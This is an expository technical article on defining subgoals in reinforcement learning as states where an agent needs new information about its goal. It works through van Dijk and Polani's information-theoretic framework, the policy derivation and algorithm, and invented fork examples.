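# Subgoals as states where an agent needs new information about its goal

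## Agents with many possible goals, and how information is measured

A subgoal is an intermediate state that helps an agent reach a further goal, as reaching a doorway helps a walker get to a chair in another room. Researchers who study planning and learning have proposed many rules for identifying subgoals, most of them based on the layout of the world. A rule can also be based on what the agent has to know about its own goal.

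Suppose someone sends a robot to one particular floor tile, out of several hundred, in a building with several rooms. In the first room, the robot needs to know little about the tile except that it is in another room and which door leads towards it. Once the robot is through the door, it no longer needs that information, and in the last room only the exact tile matters. The proposal is that an agent reaches a subgoal when some part of its goal that it had not needed before begins to guide its actions. One can compute the size of this change, in bits, from a model of the task without first deciding that doorways are special.

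The idea comes from van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv (2010), in *What do You Want to do Today?*, a paper for an artificial-life conference. Their examples include a foraging bee, which at first needs to consider only which patch to visit, and then considers the individual food sources once it has arrived. *Grounding subgoals in information transitions* (van Dijk and Polani, 2011) applied the idea to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards. The longest treatment is van Dijk's doctoral thesis, *Informational Constraints and Organisation of Behaviour* (2013).

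### One world, many goals

The underlying model is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard description of an agent that acts step by step in a partly random world. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function that assigns a number to each transition. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In the navigation tasks, a state is the grid cell where the agent stands. The actions are moves north, east, south and west, and a move into a wall has no effect.

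An ordinary MDP has one reward function and so only one task, which is not enough for an agent whose goals vary. As van Dijk points out, being in the kitchen does not determine whether to make tea or a sandwich. He therefore uses a family of MDPs with the same states, actions and transition probabilities. Only the reward function differs, with one for each goal g in a goal set. The agent receives one goal from the set at the start of a run and keeps it throughout.

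Formally, a goal g is an index that selects a reward function, so the goal could be to reach a place, to stay away from something, or to end up with more food than before. Where the goal comes from doesn't matter. Van Dijk and colleagues mention a dog that obeys its master's command and a hungry predator that settles on its prey. They exclude agents that pursue several goals at once, and they don't assume that an agent whose behaviour looks goal-directed must represent its goal explicitly.

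What the agent does is its policy, written π(a|s,g): the probability of action a in state s when the goal is g. To compare policies one needs the utility of an action, which is the reward that the agent can expect from taking it and following the policy afterwards:

U(s,g,a) = Σ P(s′|s,a) [ R(g,s,a,s′) + γ Σ π(a′|s′,g) U(s′,g,a′) ]

The first sum runs over possible next states s′ and the second over the next action a′. R is the reward for goal g. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards relative to immediate ones. The 2010 paper uses a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9. If the next step reaches the goal, its utility is 1. If the goal is two steps away, the first step has a utility of 0.9, and if it is eleven steps away, about 0.35, so the agent does best to take a shortest route. The thesis uses a reward of −1 for each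 step except the one that enters the goal, which also favours short routes.

Several policies often tie for best. If the goal lies two cells north and two cells east in an open room, there are six shortest routes to it, and all of them earn the same reward, as does any random mixture of them. Much of the theory depends on these ties, because van Dijk asks which of the equally good policies requires the agent to process the least information.

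### Entropy and mutual information

To make "least information" exact, van Dijk and colleagues use Claude Shannon's information theory. Its basic quantity is entropy, the uncertainty about something that can take several values:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. If there are eight equally likely goals, each has probability 1/8, so H(G) = 3 bits, and three well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the goal. Entropy is lower when some goals are more likely than others. For example, if one of the eight goals comes up half the time and the other seven share the rest equally, the entropy is about 2.4 bits. In the thesis's main navigation example, it is 9.4 bits, the same as for a choice among about 680 equally likely cells.

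Mutual information is the amount by which knowledge of one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For the goal G and the action A,

I(G;A) = H(G) − H(G|A) = H(A) − H(A|G),

where H(G|A) is the average uncertainty about the goal that remains once the action is known. Suppose that four of the eight goals call for "left" and four for "right". An onlooker who sees the agent go left can strike out four goals. Four remain, with an entropy of 2 bits, so I(G;A) = 3 − 2 = 1 bit. The other form of the equation gives the same answer from the agent's side. The action is a 50–50 matter before one knows the goal (1 bit) and certain afterwards (0 bits). Two of the goal's three bits play no part in the decision.

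In a variant of the example, going left is best for four goals, and either direction is equally good for the other four. An agent that goes right for those other four still uses 1 bit. If it flips a coin for them, it goes left three times in four overall, and the mutual information falls to about 0.31 bits. If it always goes left, whatever its goal, it uses no goal information. All three policies earn the same reward. The mutual information therefore depends on the policy as well as the task, so getting a figure for the task requires finding the policy that makes it smallest. Van Dijk and colleagues call the smallest amount with which an agent can reach a given performance the relevant goal information. In the thesis's example, it averages 1.06 bits per decision for an agent that performs as well as possible, compared with the 9.4 bits that specify the goal.

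One more quantity is necessary, because the agent always acts from some state and with some past behind it. Conditional mutual information is the mutual information between two things for someone who already knows a third:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z)

Conditioning on a third variable can increase the mutual information between two others. Suppose a room has a north door and a south door, which a walker is equally likely to enter by, and eight possible goals, four in the western half and four in the eastern half. A walker who enters from the south turns left for the western goals, and one who enters from the north turns right for them. An onlooker who knows only that the walker turned left learns nothing about the goal, so I(G;A) = 0. If the onlooker also knows which door the walker used, the turn gives 1 bit of information about the goal, so I(G;A|S) = 1. Van Dijk notes that this is the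 general pattern in goal-directed behaviour. A goal often helps little in predicting an action until one knows where the agent is, so he measures goal information conditional on the state.

Knowledge can also reduce the amount of information an action gives about the goal. Suppose the onlooker already knows that the goal is in the western half. The walker from the south is then certain to turn left, so the turn gives the onlooker 0 bits instead of 1, because its information is redundant. The definition of a subgoal uses this reduction, but replaces the onlooker's prior knowledge with the agent's own history E, the states and actions of the run so far.

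I(G;A|S), with a capital S, is an average over all states, weighted by how often the agent is in each. If the agent spends half its time in states where it needs 1 bit and half in states where it needs none, this average is 0.5 bits. I(G;A|s), with a small s, is the value for one particular state, and only these single-state values can pick out a subgoal.

### Why reinforcement learning looks for subgoals

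An agent that learns a long task one small move at a time learns slowly, and it may have to start over when the goal changes. A good subgoal helps with both problems, because the agent can learn once how to reach a doorway and reuse that skill for every goal on the other side. Such a skill is usually represented as an option, which *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines by three parts: the set of states in which the agent may start it, the policy the agent follows while it runs, and the probability of stopping in each state. In the paper's example of opening a door, the agent can start the option wherever there is a door, the policy covers reaching for, grasping and turning the knob, and the option ends when the door is open.

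The gain can be large. Sutton and colleagues built a grid of four rooms joined by hallways and gave the agent eight ready-made options, each leading from anywhere in a room to one of its exits. They then ran a planning method that repeatedly updates an estimate of each cell's value. With single moves, correct values spread outwards from the goal by one cell per round. With the hallway options, they spread one room per round, and when the goal was a hallway cell, the whole grid had accurate values after two rounds. They acknowledge that this was a favourable case. When they moved the goal to the middle of a room, the agent needed single moves as well as the hallway options to solve the task, though the combination still came close to the right values everywhere by the fourth round. They also warn that adding options indiscriminately can slow planning.

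So it matters which options an agent has, and in this experiment the researchers supplied them by hand. By 2010 there were many algorithms for finding subgoals automatically. Van Dijk and colleagues object that each one starts from its designer's assumption about what makes a good subgoal, such as a bottleneck state that many paths must pass through, and that hardly anyone had compared the results. They wanted a definition that follows from something more general. *Grounding subgoals in information transitions* (2011) finds the states where an agent needs new information about its goal, treats them as subgoals, and builds options from them automatically.

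### The parsimony hypothesis

The more general principle they chose is that organisms use information sparingly. Processing it uses energy, so an animal that takes in and processes only what it needs will have more energy left for survival and reproduction than one that processes more. Van Dijk and colleagues call this the information parsimony hypothesis, which they assume and do not test. The mathematics doesn't depend on this assumption, since the least information that a task requires is a well-defined number whether or not any animal comes near it. But the hypothesis gives a reason to expect that real agents organise their behaviour around that number.

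They support it with estimates that the retina accounts for 10% of a resting blowfly's energy consumption and the brain for 20% of a human's, and with the example of cave-dwelling fish, whose useless eyes have degenerated. This evidence makes it plausible that nervous tissue uses a lot of energy and that evolution removes it when it is idle, but it doesn't show that the energy used depends on the number of bits.

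Niven, Anderson and Laughlin (2007) provide better evidence on that point in *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding*. They recorded from light-sensitive cells in the intact retinas of four fly species and estimated how much ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel, each cell consumed. In bright light, the cells of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* transmitted about 200 bits per second and those of a large fleshfly about 1,000. The high-capacity cells used more energy per bit, and in complete darkness they consumed roughly twenty times as much as the fruit fly's. Unused capacity therefore consumes energy, much as the hypothesis requires. But within any one cell, the energy used per bit fell as the cell transmitted more, by a factor of about three in the fruit fly and about ten in the two large species. An animal probably saves more energy by having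 a smaller channel than by sending less through a large one. This fits better with reading the theory's bits as the size of the channel an agent must maintain than as a fixed penalty for each bit used. These measurements come from cells in the eye, and it is a further guess that memory for goals uses energy in a similar way.

Van Dijk starts his thesis by addressing the objection that brains are full of redundancy. Shortly after Shannon founded information theory, Horace Barlow and Fred Attneave predicted that the brain would recode sensory messages to remove their redundancy. Barlow later gave up this prediction. The higher levels of the brain have many more neurons than the lower ones, which suggests that redundancy increases at higher levels, and a tightly compressed code would be badly suited to the brain's work.

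Van Dijk replies that Barlow and Attneave were predicting something different. They expected the brain to store relevant information as compactly as possible, whereas the parsimony hypothesis is that it leaves out irrelevant information, which it could do without storing the rest compactly. He argues that redundancy even strengthens the case for the hypothesis, because if the brain holds ten copies of every bit, each irrelevant bit it drops saves ten. This reply removes the contradiction, but it gives no positive evidence that brains discard irrelevant information about their goals. Settling that question needs experiments on people and animals.

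## How much an agent must know about its goal in each state

To calculate relevant goal information, one has to search for the policy that uses the least information about the goal while still performing at a given level. Van Dijk and colleagues write the search as a minimisation over π(a|s,g):

minimise I(G;A|S) − β E[U(S,G,A)]

The first term is the average goal information per decision. The second is the expected utility, averaged over states, goals and the actions that the policy selects, and it has a minus sign because more utility is better. The number β sets how much extra information is justified by each unit of expected utility gained. With β = 2, for example, a policy change that raises expected utility by 0.1 is worthwhile if it uses less than 0.2 extra units of information. The agent performs well when β is high, but as β falls it uses less information and accepts a lower reward.

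Van Dijk's thesis poses the same problem with a performance floor:

minimise I(G;A|S) subject to E[U(S,G,A)] ≥ C

C is the minimum expected utility the agent must reach, and β becomes the Lagrange multiplier used to turn the constrained problem into an unconstrained one. A higher C corresponds to a higher β. *A space of goals* (2021), which deals with agents that can process only limited information, poses the same kind of problem for information about the state, but requires the agent to obtain exactly the stated utility. The difference rarely matters, because an agent that minimises information has no reason to exceed C unless doing so requires no extra information.

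Both forms condition on the state S. In the earlier example of a room with two doors, I(G;A) was 0 even though the walker used a full bit of goal information at each entrance. An agent that minimised I(G;A) could therefore bring it down to 0 while still consulting its goal at every step. Conditioning on S prevents this. It also assumes that the agent knows where it is, and does not count the information it needs to know this. The joint problem below drops that assumption.

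### Deriving the policy

The derivation is easier to follow if one first rewrites the information as a distance between two policies. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, do this for the same quantity. When the weight p(s) of each state does not depend on the goal, their expression becomes

I(G;A|S) = Σ p(s) p(g) Σ π(a|s,g) log [ π(a|s,g) / p(a|s) ]

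where the first sum runs over states and goals and the second over actions. Here p(a|s) = Σ p(g) π(a|s,g) is the probability of action a in state s for someone who doesn't know the goal. Strouse and colleagues compare it to a habit. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is 0 when the two are the same. The agent thus uses goal information in a state to the extent that its goal makes it depart from its habit there.

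Now change one entry of the policy, π(a|s,g), by a small amount, and hold the utilities fixed. The total changes at a rate made up of these parts:

- The logarithm contributes p(s)p(g) log[π(a|s,g)/p(a|s)].
- The entry also appears inside the logarithm, in the numerator and, through the habit, in the denominator. This adds p(s)p(g) and subtracts p(s)p(g), so the two cancel.
- The utility term contributes −β p(s)p(g) U(s,g,a).
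- The probabilities for each pair of state and goal must sum to 1, which adds a multiplier λ(s,g) that is the same for every action.

At the minimum, the parts sum to zero. Dividing by p(s)p(g) and rearranging gives

log [ π(a|s,g) / p(a|s) ] = β U(s,g,a) − constant

and taking exponentials gives the solution:

π(a|s,g) = p(a|s) exp(β U(s,g,a)) / Z(s,g)

Z(s,g) is the sum of p(a|s) exp(β U(s,g,a)) over all actions, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The exponential assumes natural logarithms; if information is measured in bits, a power of 2 replaces the exponential, which only rescales β. The agent starts from its habit in this state and shifts it towards the actions that are good for its current goal, and β determines how far.

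This formula appears in Van Dijk's thesis with exp(−βU). The minus sign must be a slip, because it would make the worst action the most attractive and doesn't follow from the derivative just above it. An earlier chapter, on agents with a single task, has the plus sign.

Consider the formula at a fork with two equally likely goals, one to the left and one to the right, where the correct turn has a utility of 1 and the wrong turn 0. By symmetry the habit is 50–50, so the agent turns correctly with probability exp(β)/(exp(β) + 1). At β = 1 it is right 73% of the time and uses 0.16 bits. At β = 2 it is right 88% of the time and uses 0.47 bits, and at β = 3 it is right 95% of the time and uses 0.72 bits. As β grows without limit, its accuracy approaches 100% and the information it uses approaches one bit.

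### Computing the policy

The formula is not yet an answer, because its right-hand side depends on the policy too. The habit is an average of the policy over goals, and the utility of an action depends on what the agent does afterwards. Van Dijk and colleagues solve it by repetition, with a procedure that earlier work had developed for single tasks. Adapted to many goals, it runs as follows:

1. Make every action equally likely in every state and for every goal, and set all utilities to 0.
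2. Average the policy over goals to obtain the habit p(a|s).
3. Compute a new policy from the formula, using the current habit and utilities.
4. Recompute each utility from the immediate reward and the current utilities of the states that may follow.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the policy and the utilities hardly change from one round to the next.

Steps 2 and 3 come from the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which engineers use to find how far they can compress a signal without exceeding a given level of error. Step 4 is value iteration, a standard way to solve MDPs. The even start in step 1 matters because step 3 multiplies by the habit, so an action with zero probability stays at zero.

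The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm provably finds the minimum when the value assigned to each choice is fixed. Here those values are utilities, which change whenever the policy does, although the derivation held them constant. Van Dijk acknowledges that nobody has proved that the combined procedure converges, but reports that it converges well in practice. Convergence is less of a concern for an agent that must perform optimally. Once the utilities have settled at their best values, the set of best actions for each state and goal no longer changes, and the remaining problem is convex, so it has no false minima where the procedure could get stuck. This argument doesn't cover agents that perform below the optimum, so results for them are less certain.

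β can't literally be infinite on a computer. Van Dijk uses a million, since much larger values make the exponentials overflow. The other end of the range has a trap as well. With β at exactly 0, performance drops out of the problem, and any policy that ignores the goal is a solution, even a useless one. As β approaches 0 without reaching it, the intended solution is the best policy available to an agent that doesn't look at its goal.

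The standard version of the method also gives every state the same weight, however often the agent visits it, so the agent gains nothing by choosing a route through states where it needs less information. Strouse and colleagues instead weight each state by how often the policy visits it. This adds a term to their learning rule, which changes which states the agent visits as well as what it does in them.

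### How much information the agent needs

The number of actions puts a ceiling on the amount, whatever the number of goals. An action can't carry more information about the goal than the uncertainty about the action itself, and that uncertainty is greatest when all actions are equally likely:

I(G;A|s) ≤ H(A|s) ≤ log₂ |A|

|A| is the number of actions. With four moves the ceiling is 2 bits. It takes 13.3 bits to name one tile among 10,000, but the robot that has to reach the tile still needs at most 2 of them for its next step. Walls lower the ceiling further, since a sensible agent doesn't walk into them. A cell beside a wall has three useful moves and a ceiling of 1.58 bits, and a doorway has two and a ceiling of 1 bit.

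In the thesis, an agent that performs as well as possible needs an average of 1.06 bits of information about its goal in each cell. This is about half the 2-bit ceiling and 11% of the 9.4 bits needed to identify the goal. Van Dijk interprets this as a lower limit on the average load of a working memory for goals. In his model, a persistent memory stores the whole goal, and the working memory contains only the part that guides the present action. The agent must still remember the other 8.3 bits because it will need some of them later. A working memory of exactly 1.06 bits would be too small because some cells require more than the average.

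An agent that can tolerate mistakes needs less information about its goal. In their six-room grid, van Dijk and colleagues varied β and plotted expected utility against goal information. The curve rises steeply and then flattens. With half the information that optimal behaviour requires, the agent achieved close to 90% of the maximum utility. The curve for the fork has much the same shape, with 88% correct turns for 0.47 bits. The policy formula explains why the first bits raise utility more than later ones. When two actions differ little in utility, their exponential factors are nearly equal, so the agent follows its habit. It therefore saves information first where mistakes reduce utility least, and the second half of the information removes errors that were rare or had little effect on utility.

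The 90% figure should be read cautiously because it depends on how the task assigns rewards. It makes sense with the 2010 paper's rewards, which are never negative, but would have no clear meaning under the thesis's rewards, which make every score zero or negative.

### Why the agent acts alike for different goals

Suppose that two actions are equally good for the present goal. Their exponential factors are then equal, and the formula reduces to

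π(a|s,g) / π(a′|s,g) = p(a|s) / p(a′|s)

When two actions are equally good, the agent chooses between them in the proportions of its habit, which strengthens the habit. In the earlier example, where four of eight goals require "left" and four allow either direction, coin flips for the flexible goals gave 75% left turns and 0.31 bits. In the next round of the algorithm, the agent goes left 75% of the time for the flexible goals, so the habit rises to 87.5% and the information falls to 0.14 bits. Another round lowers the information to 0.07 bits. In the end, the agent always goes left and uses no information about its goal.

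If the goals conflict, the best policy can be a mixture of actions. Suppose four goals require left, two require right and two allow either. An agent that always goes left for the flexible goals uses 0.81 bits, and one that flips a coin for them uses 0.70. The minimum is 0.69 bits, which the agent reaches by going left two-thirds of the time for the flexible goals, the same proportion as among the six goals that require a particular direction. If every goal allows both directions, the agent reaches the minimum with any ratio of left to right that is the same for all goals. Many policies then reach the minimum, and the algorithm's starting point determines which one it finds.

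In the room world, this sharing of actions produces preferred paths. Van Dijk calculated how likely the agent is to be in each cell at a random moment under two policies, one that minimises goal information and one that picks evenly among all the optimal moves. Both take shortest routes, but under the minimising policy the agent has a high probability of being in cells in line with the doorways. These cells form a lattice, and he calls the behaviour ritualised.

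The tie rule explains at least part of the pattern. If a door in the east wall lies to the north-east, an agent heading for any goal beyond it can go north or east first. Once the agent is level with the door, the best move is east for all those goals. Where the habit favours north, the agent reaches the door's row early and follows it through the door, whatever its exact goal. Since the two policies earn equal rewards, the lattice results from the pressure to save information, not from any advantage in speed.

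Van Dijk and colleagues see a further consequence that resembles least-commitment planning, in which a planner puts off each choice until something forces it. An agent that takes actions suited to many goals rules out few of them, so if its goal changed on the way, its earlier actions would be more likely to suit the new goal too. This flexibility is a by-product that the model doesn't reward, because the goal never changes during a run. They also raise the objection that putting off a decision can be dangerous, as it is for a driver who turns the wheel at the last moment. They answer that the reward function should already include such risks, so that a dangerous delay is not optimal. That is right within the model, but the person who writes the reward function still has to think of the risks.

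The other consequence is that the agent hides its goal. Mutual information is symmetric, so the less an agent uses its goal to choose an action, the less an observer can learn about the goal from that action. Strouse and colleagues used this to train an agent, Alice, to reveal or hide a goal that another agent, Bob, had to infer by watching her. They trained Alice alone, adding a bonus or a penalty for I(G;A|S) to her reward. In two simple games, Bob later earned more when Alice had trained with the bonus and less when she had trained with the penalty.

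The concealment applies only to single decisions. Over a whole run, an observer can combine what each step reveals, and an agent that stops on its goal has revealed all 9.4 bits, however few it used per step.

### Trading goal information against state information

So far we have assumed that the agent knows its position. Relevant goal information is modelled on an older quantity, relevant information, which is the least an agent must know about its state to perform a single task. Van Dijk illustrates relevant information with an open 7-by-14 grid. To reach a goal in the north-west corner optimally, the agent needs only 0.35 bits of information about its position per step, because north and west are safe choices almost everywhere. For a goal in the centre, it needs 1.19 bits. An agent that can't see its position at all still does fairly well with the corner goal (expected utility 0.67), but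 much worse with the central one (0.13).

An agent with many goals uses both kinds of information, and they may have different costs. The joint problem gives each its own price:

minimise (1 − α) I(G;A|S) + α I(S;A|G) − β E[U(S,G,A)]

I(S;A|G) is the information about the state that the agent uses when its goal is given. The weight α ranges from 0 to 1. The objective penalizes only goal information when α is 0, as in the original problem, and only state information when α is 1.

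The derivation goes through as before. The second information term adds α log[π(a|s,g)/p(a|g)] to the derivative, where p(a|g) is how often the agent takes action a for goal g, averaged over all states. Setting the total to zero now gives

log π(a|s,g) = (1 − α) log p(a|s) + α log p(a|g) + β U(s,g,a) − constant

and therefore

π(a|s,g) = p(a|s)^(1−α) p(a|g)^α exp(β U(s,g,a)) / Z(s,g)

The agent now has two habits: what it usually does in this state, p(a|s), and what it usually does for this goal, p(a|g). It relies more on the habit that reduces the more heavily penalized kind of information. The thesis's printed formula swaps the two exponents and repeats the earlier minus sign error. The swap is visible when α = 0, because the formula should then reduce to the earlier one with p(a|s), but the printed version leaves p(a|g).

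Van Dijk solved the joint problem in a six-room world for the whole range of α and performance. He found that, below optimal performance, an agent can exchange one kind of information for the other without losing utility. An agent that observes its position more precisely can consider its goal in less detail, and vice versa. At optimal performance, he reports, the relative weight of the two kinds makes no difference, because the agent needs the same amount of each regardless.

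That can't be true of every task. Suppose an agent is in one of two rooms with one of two goals, all combinations equally likely, and chooses left or right once. In the second room, goal 1 requires right and goal 2 requires left. In the first room, goal 2 requires left, but goal 1 allows either. If the agent goes left when either is allowed, it can ignore its goal in the first room, and it uses 0.5 bits of goal information and 0.5 bits of state information on average. If it goes right, its action depends only on the goal, so it uses 1 bit of goal information and no state information. Both policies are optimal for the task, so the choice between them depends on how heavily each kind of information is penalized. Whether α matters at the optimum therefore depends on which ties between optimal actions the task contains.

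### Equal amounts of different information

Relevant goal information is a number of bits and doesn't specify which ones. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why that matters. An agent stands on a line of whole numbers and can move one step up or down to reach a goal. Its distance from the goal determines exactly how well it can expect to do, but the distance alone doesn't determine which way to go. The distance may take many bits to write down, but the agent needs only one bit, for the direction, to choose its move.

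Hyeon and colleagues therefore call a compressed description Z of the goal action-sufficient if I(A;G|S,Z) = 0, meaning that once the state and Z are known, the full goal adds no information about the best action. They found the same problem in practice with agents that learn from recorded data, on simulated tasks from the OGBench benchmark. Some agents used a goal description trained to predict values, and others used one trained to choose actions. Even when all agents received correct subgoals, those with the value-based description succeeded much less often than the others, although their value estimates reliably ranked states along the route.

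Two states can also require the same amount of information about the goal but different information. Suppose a robot comes to a junction where it must know whether its tile is in the east or west wing, and then enters a room where it must know whether the tile is in the northern or southern half. If the possibilities are equally likely and every other choice is free, it needs 1 bit in each place. A one-bit working memory is large enough for both, but the robot has to replace its contents on the way. If the second place is instead another junction where the robot has to choose between east and west, it still needs 1 bit there, but it already has that bit. I(G;A|s) is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the robot needs new information.

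## New and discarded goal information along a trajectory

Whether a junction requires new information depends on what the agent has used before it gets there. As an agent in van Dijk's model moves, it loads parts of its goal from persistent memory into working memory and unloads parts it no longer needs. It usually still needs some of the same information at the next step, so it can keep that part and load only the rest. Van Dijk set out to find the least information the agent has to load in each state and how much it can unload there.

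This requires a record of what the agent has already used. For this he takes the history of the run, which lists every state and action before the present state:

E = (S₀, A₀, S₁, A₁, …, Sₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁)

The history stands in for the contents of working memory. This works because an action that depended on the goal gives information about the goal. If a robot went through the east door because its tile is in the east wing, anyone who knows the robot's policy can work out the wing from that move.

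New goal information in state s is the information that the goal and the present action share once the history is known:

I(G;A|E,s) = H(G|E,s) − H(G|A,E,s)

A companion who has followed the robot from the start and knows its policy can learn about the goal from its actions. New goal information is how much the companion learns about the goal, on average, from the robot's next action. If the companion could already predict that action, the robot is acting on information it has used before, and the new goal information is 0.

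Discarded goal information swaps the history and the action:

I(G;E|A,s) = H(G|A,s) − H(G|E,A,s)

An observer who arrives late sees only where the robot is and what it does next. Discarded goal information is how much more this observer would learn about the goal from a recording of the run so far. It measures information that guided earlier decisions but the robot doesn't need for the present one.

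A transition state is a state where new goal information, discarded goal information or both are markedly high. The abstract of *Grounding subgoals in information transitions* defines transition states by new information alone. The thesis adds discarded information to the definition.

### When the past predicts the action

Both quantities become easier to interpret when one rewrites them with the chain rule for mutual information. According to this rule, what two things together reveal about a third is what one of them reveals, plus what the other adds once the first is known. Since the order doesn't matter, there are two ways to split what the goal and the history reveal about the action:

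I(A;G,E|s) = I(A;G|s) + I(A;E|G,s)

I(A;G,E|s) = I(A;E|s) + I(A;G|E,s)

The agent chooses its action from the policy π(a|s,g), which depends only on the state and the goal. For someone who knows both, the history can't improve the prediction of the action, so I(A;E|G,s) = 0. Setting the two lines equal then gives

I(G;A|E,s) = I(G;A|s) − I(A;E|s)

New goal information is therefore the goal information the agent needs in the state, minus the amount by which its past predicts its present action. It is high only when the goal matters in the state and the past predicts the agent's action there poorly. At a junction where the robot repeats an earlier choice, the goal matters but the past fully predicts the action, so the two terms cancel.

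Van Dijk expects transitions in states "where the local policy is independent of past experiences". This is only part of the condition for needing new goal information, because the action must also depend on the goal. In a corridor with one sensible move, the action is independent of the past, but it is the same for every goal, so the agent needs no goal information there.

The chain rule also applies to what the history and the action reveal about the goal:

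I(G;E,A|s) = I(G;A|s) + I(G;E|A,s) = I(G;E|s) + I(G;A|E,s)

Substituting the result for new goal information and cancelling I(G;A|s) leaves

I(G;E|A,s) = I(G;E|s) − I(A;E|s)

Discarded goal information is the information the past gives about the goal, minus the same overlap I(A;E|s). The overlap is the goal information that guided earlier actions and also guides the present one, so it is neither new nor discarded. Because the overlap can't be negative, new goal information never exceeds the goal information the agent needs in the state. New goal information must therefore be small where the agent needs little information about the goal, but it can be small or large where the agent needs a lot.

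The derivation requires an agent without habits of its own. If a person tends to keep walking straight ahead, their past predicts their next step even when the goal is known. I(A;E|G,s) is then above 0 and has to be added back to the formulas for both new and discarded information.

The identities also hold only if I(G;A|s) uses the goals of the agents that actually reach state s in a run. These are mostly agents whose goals led them there, whereas the minimisation that yields the policy can give every goal its original probability in every state. One therefore can't subtract I(A;E|s) from a map of relevant goal information calculated with the original probabilities.

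### How much of the past to include

In 2010, van Dijk and colleagues conditioned on past actions but not on past states. Their measure of new goal information was

I(G;A|A₀, …, Aₜ₋₁, s)

An action can be ambiguous without the state in which the agent took it. In the earlier room with two doors, a left turn leads west from the south door but east from the north door. Suppose the routes from both doors then merge at a second junction, where the walker must again choose between west and east. Someone who knows only that the walker first turned left can't tell which way the goal lies, so the 2010 measure counts 1 bit as new at the second junction. The thesis definition includes the starting door in the history, so the earlier turn determines the direction and the new goal information is 0. This is the right answer because the walker has already used this bit.

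In general, removing the states from the history can't make the past a better predictor of the present action, so I(A;E|s) stays the same or falls, and the measure of new goal information stays the same or rises. The 2010 figure is therefore never lower than the thesis figure for the same set of runs.

In the grid worlds, the two definitions usually agree. Moves there are deterministic and an optimal agent doesn't walk into walls, so one can recover every earlier cell by tracing the past moves back from the present cell. The definitions differ if moves can fail at random or if a suboptimal agent walks into walls, since a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was.

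The length of the history also affects what counts as new. Van Dijk and colleagues averaged their measure over sequences of up to five steps, whereas the thesis definition goes back to the start of the run. A cut-off has the same effect as leaving out states, because information the agent last used before the cut-off counts as new when the agent needs it again.

### Two forks

The two-lane example below is invented to illustrate these quantities and doesn't come from van Dijk's publications. An agent comes to a fork and takes the left or right lane. The lanes merge into a corridor, which leads to a second fork with a left and a right exit. The goal consists of two independent fair bits, x and y, so there are four equally likely goals and H(G) = 2 bits. The agent earns one reward for the correct lane and another for the correct exit, and it always chooses correctly.

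The correct lane depends on x. In version A, the correct exit depends on y. In version B, it depends on x again, and y has no effect.

At the second fork, half the goals call for the left exit and half for the right one in both versions, so the agent needs 1 bit: I(G;A|s) = 1. Its history shows which lane it took, and hence x, so I(G;E|s) = 1 in both versions as well. The only difference is in how well the lane predicts the exit. In version A it is no help, because x and y are independent, and I(A;E|s) = 0. In version B it determines the exit, and I(A;E|s) = 1. The identities then give these values, in bits:

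| Place | Needed, I(G;A\|s) | Past about goal, I(G;E\|s) | Overlap, I(A;E\|s) | New | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fork, A and B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Corridor, A and B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second fork, A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second fork, B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The second fork is a transition state in version A, where the agent has to replace x with y, but not in version B, where the agent uses x again.

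The measure can also take intermediate values. Suppose that in version A the bits are no longer independent, and y equals x three times out of four. The lane now predicts the exit imperfectly, with I(A;E|s) = 0.19 bits, and both new and discarded goal information at the second fork fall from 1 to 0.81 bits. Whether 0.81 bits is enough for a transition state depends on how one defines "markedly high".

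Merging the lanes affects both new and discarded goal information. Suppose instead that a wall keeps them separate and each lane has its own second fork. Everyone at the left lane's fork has the same x, so x can now be inferred from the agent's location as well as its history. In version B, all these agents take the same exit, so they need 0 bits of goal information at the fork. (Using the original probabilities of the four goals would give 1 bit, which is the error described above.) In version A, the new goal information is still 1 bit because y is still unknown. But discarded goal information drops from 1 bit to 0, because the latecomer can tell x from the lane and would learn nothing more from the recording.

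At this fork, as when the lanes merged, the agent has no use for x and can drop it from working memory. Discarded goal information therefore excludes whatever the agent's location still reveals about its earlier choices. It can become large only where routes that agents took for different reasons meet, such as at a doorway.

### Memory that forgets

In the corridor of version B, 1 bit counts as discarded even though the agent needs it again a few steps later, because "discarded" means only that the current action doesn't depend on the information. An agent that actually unloaded x in the corridor would have to load it again at the second fork, even though the new goal information there is 0.

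An agent with a one-bit working memory may have to discard goal information and load it again later. Suppose version A had a third fork, after the exits have merged, where the correct turn depends on x. The agent would have to load x again there, because it had to overwrite x with y to choose an exit at the second fork. The new goal information would still be 0, because the history includes the choice of lane, which predicts the turn. Van Dijk presents his quantities as lower bounds on the flow into and out of the working memory. This is correct for loading, since the agent always has to load at least the new goal information. But it can load exactly that amount in every state only if its memory is large enough to keep everything it will need again. If the memory is smaller, calculating new goal information from only the recent steps of the history may give a value closer to what the agent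 has to load.

Discarded goal information fits the picture of a flow less well. If the corridor is ten cells long, it is 1 bit in every cell, though the agent can unload x only once. It behaves like a running total of everything the agent has used and doesn't currently need, minus what the agent's location reveals. Van Dijk's wording allows for this, since he describes it as information that was available in the working memory "at some point" in the past. To find the step where the agent can first unload something, one has to look for places where the total rises.

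### Adding up a run

New goal information does add up over a run. By the chain rule, what the complete history reveals about the goal is the sum of what each action adds to the history before it:

I(G;E at the end) = Σ I(G;Aₜ|Eₜ₋₁,Sₜ)

This sum has no separate terms for the states, because each new state depends only on the previous state and action, which the history already includes. *CIG* (2026) uses the same kind of sum for exploration. There, the unknown is how the environment works, and each step counts only for the information it adds to the agent's earlier observations.

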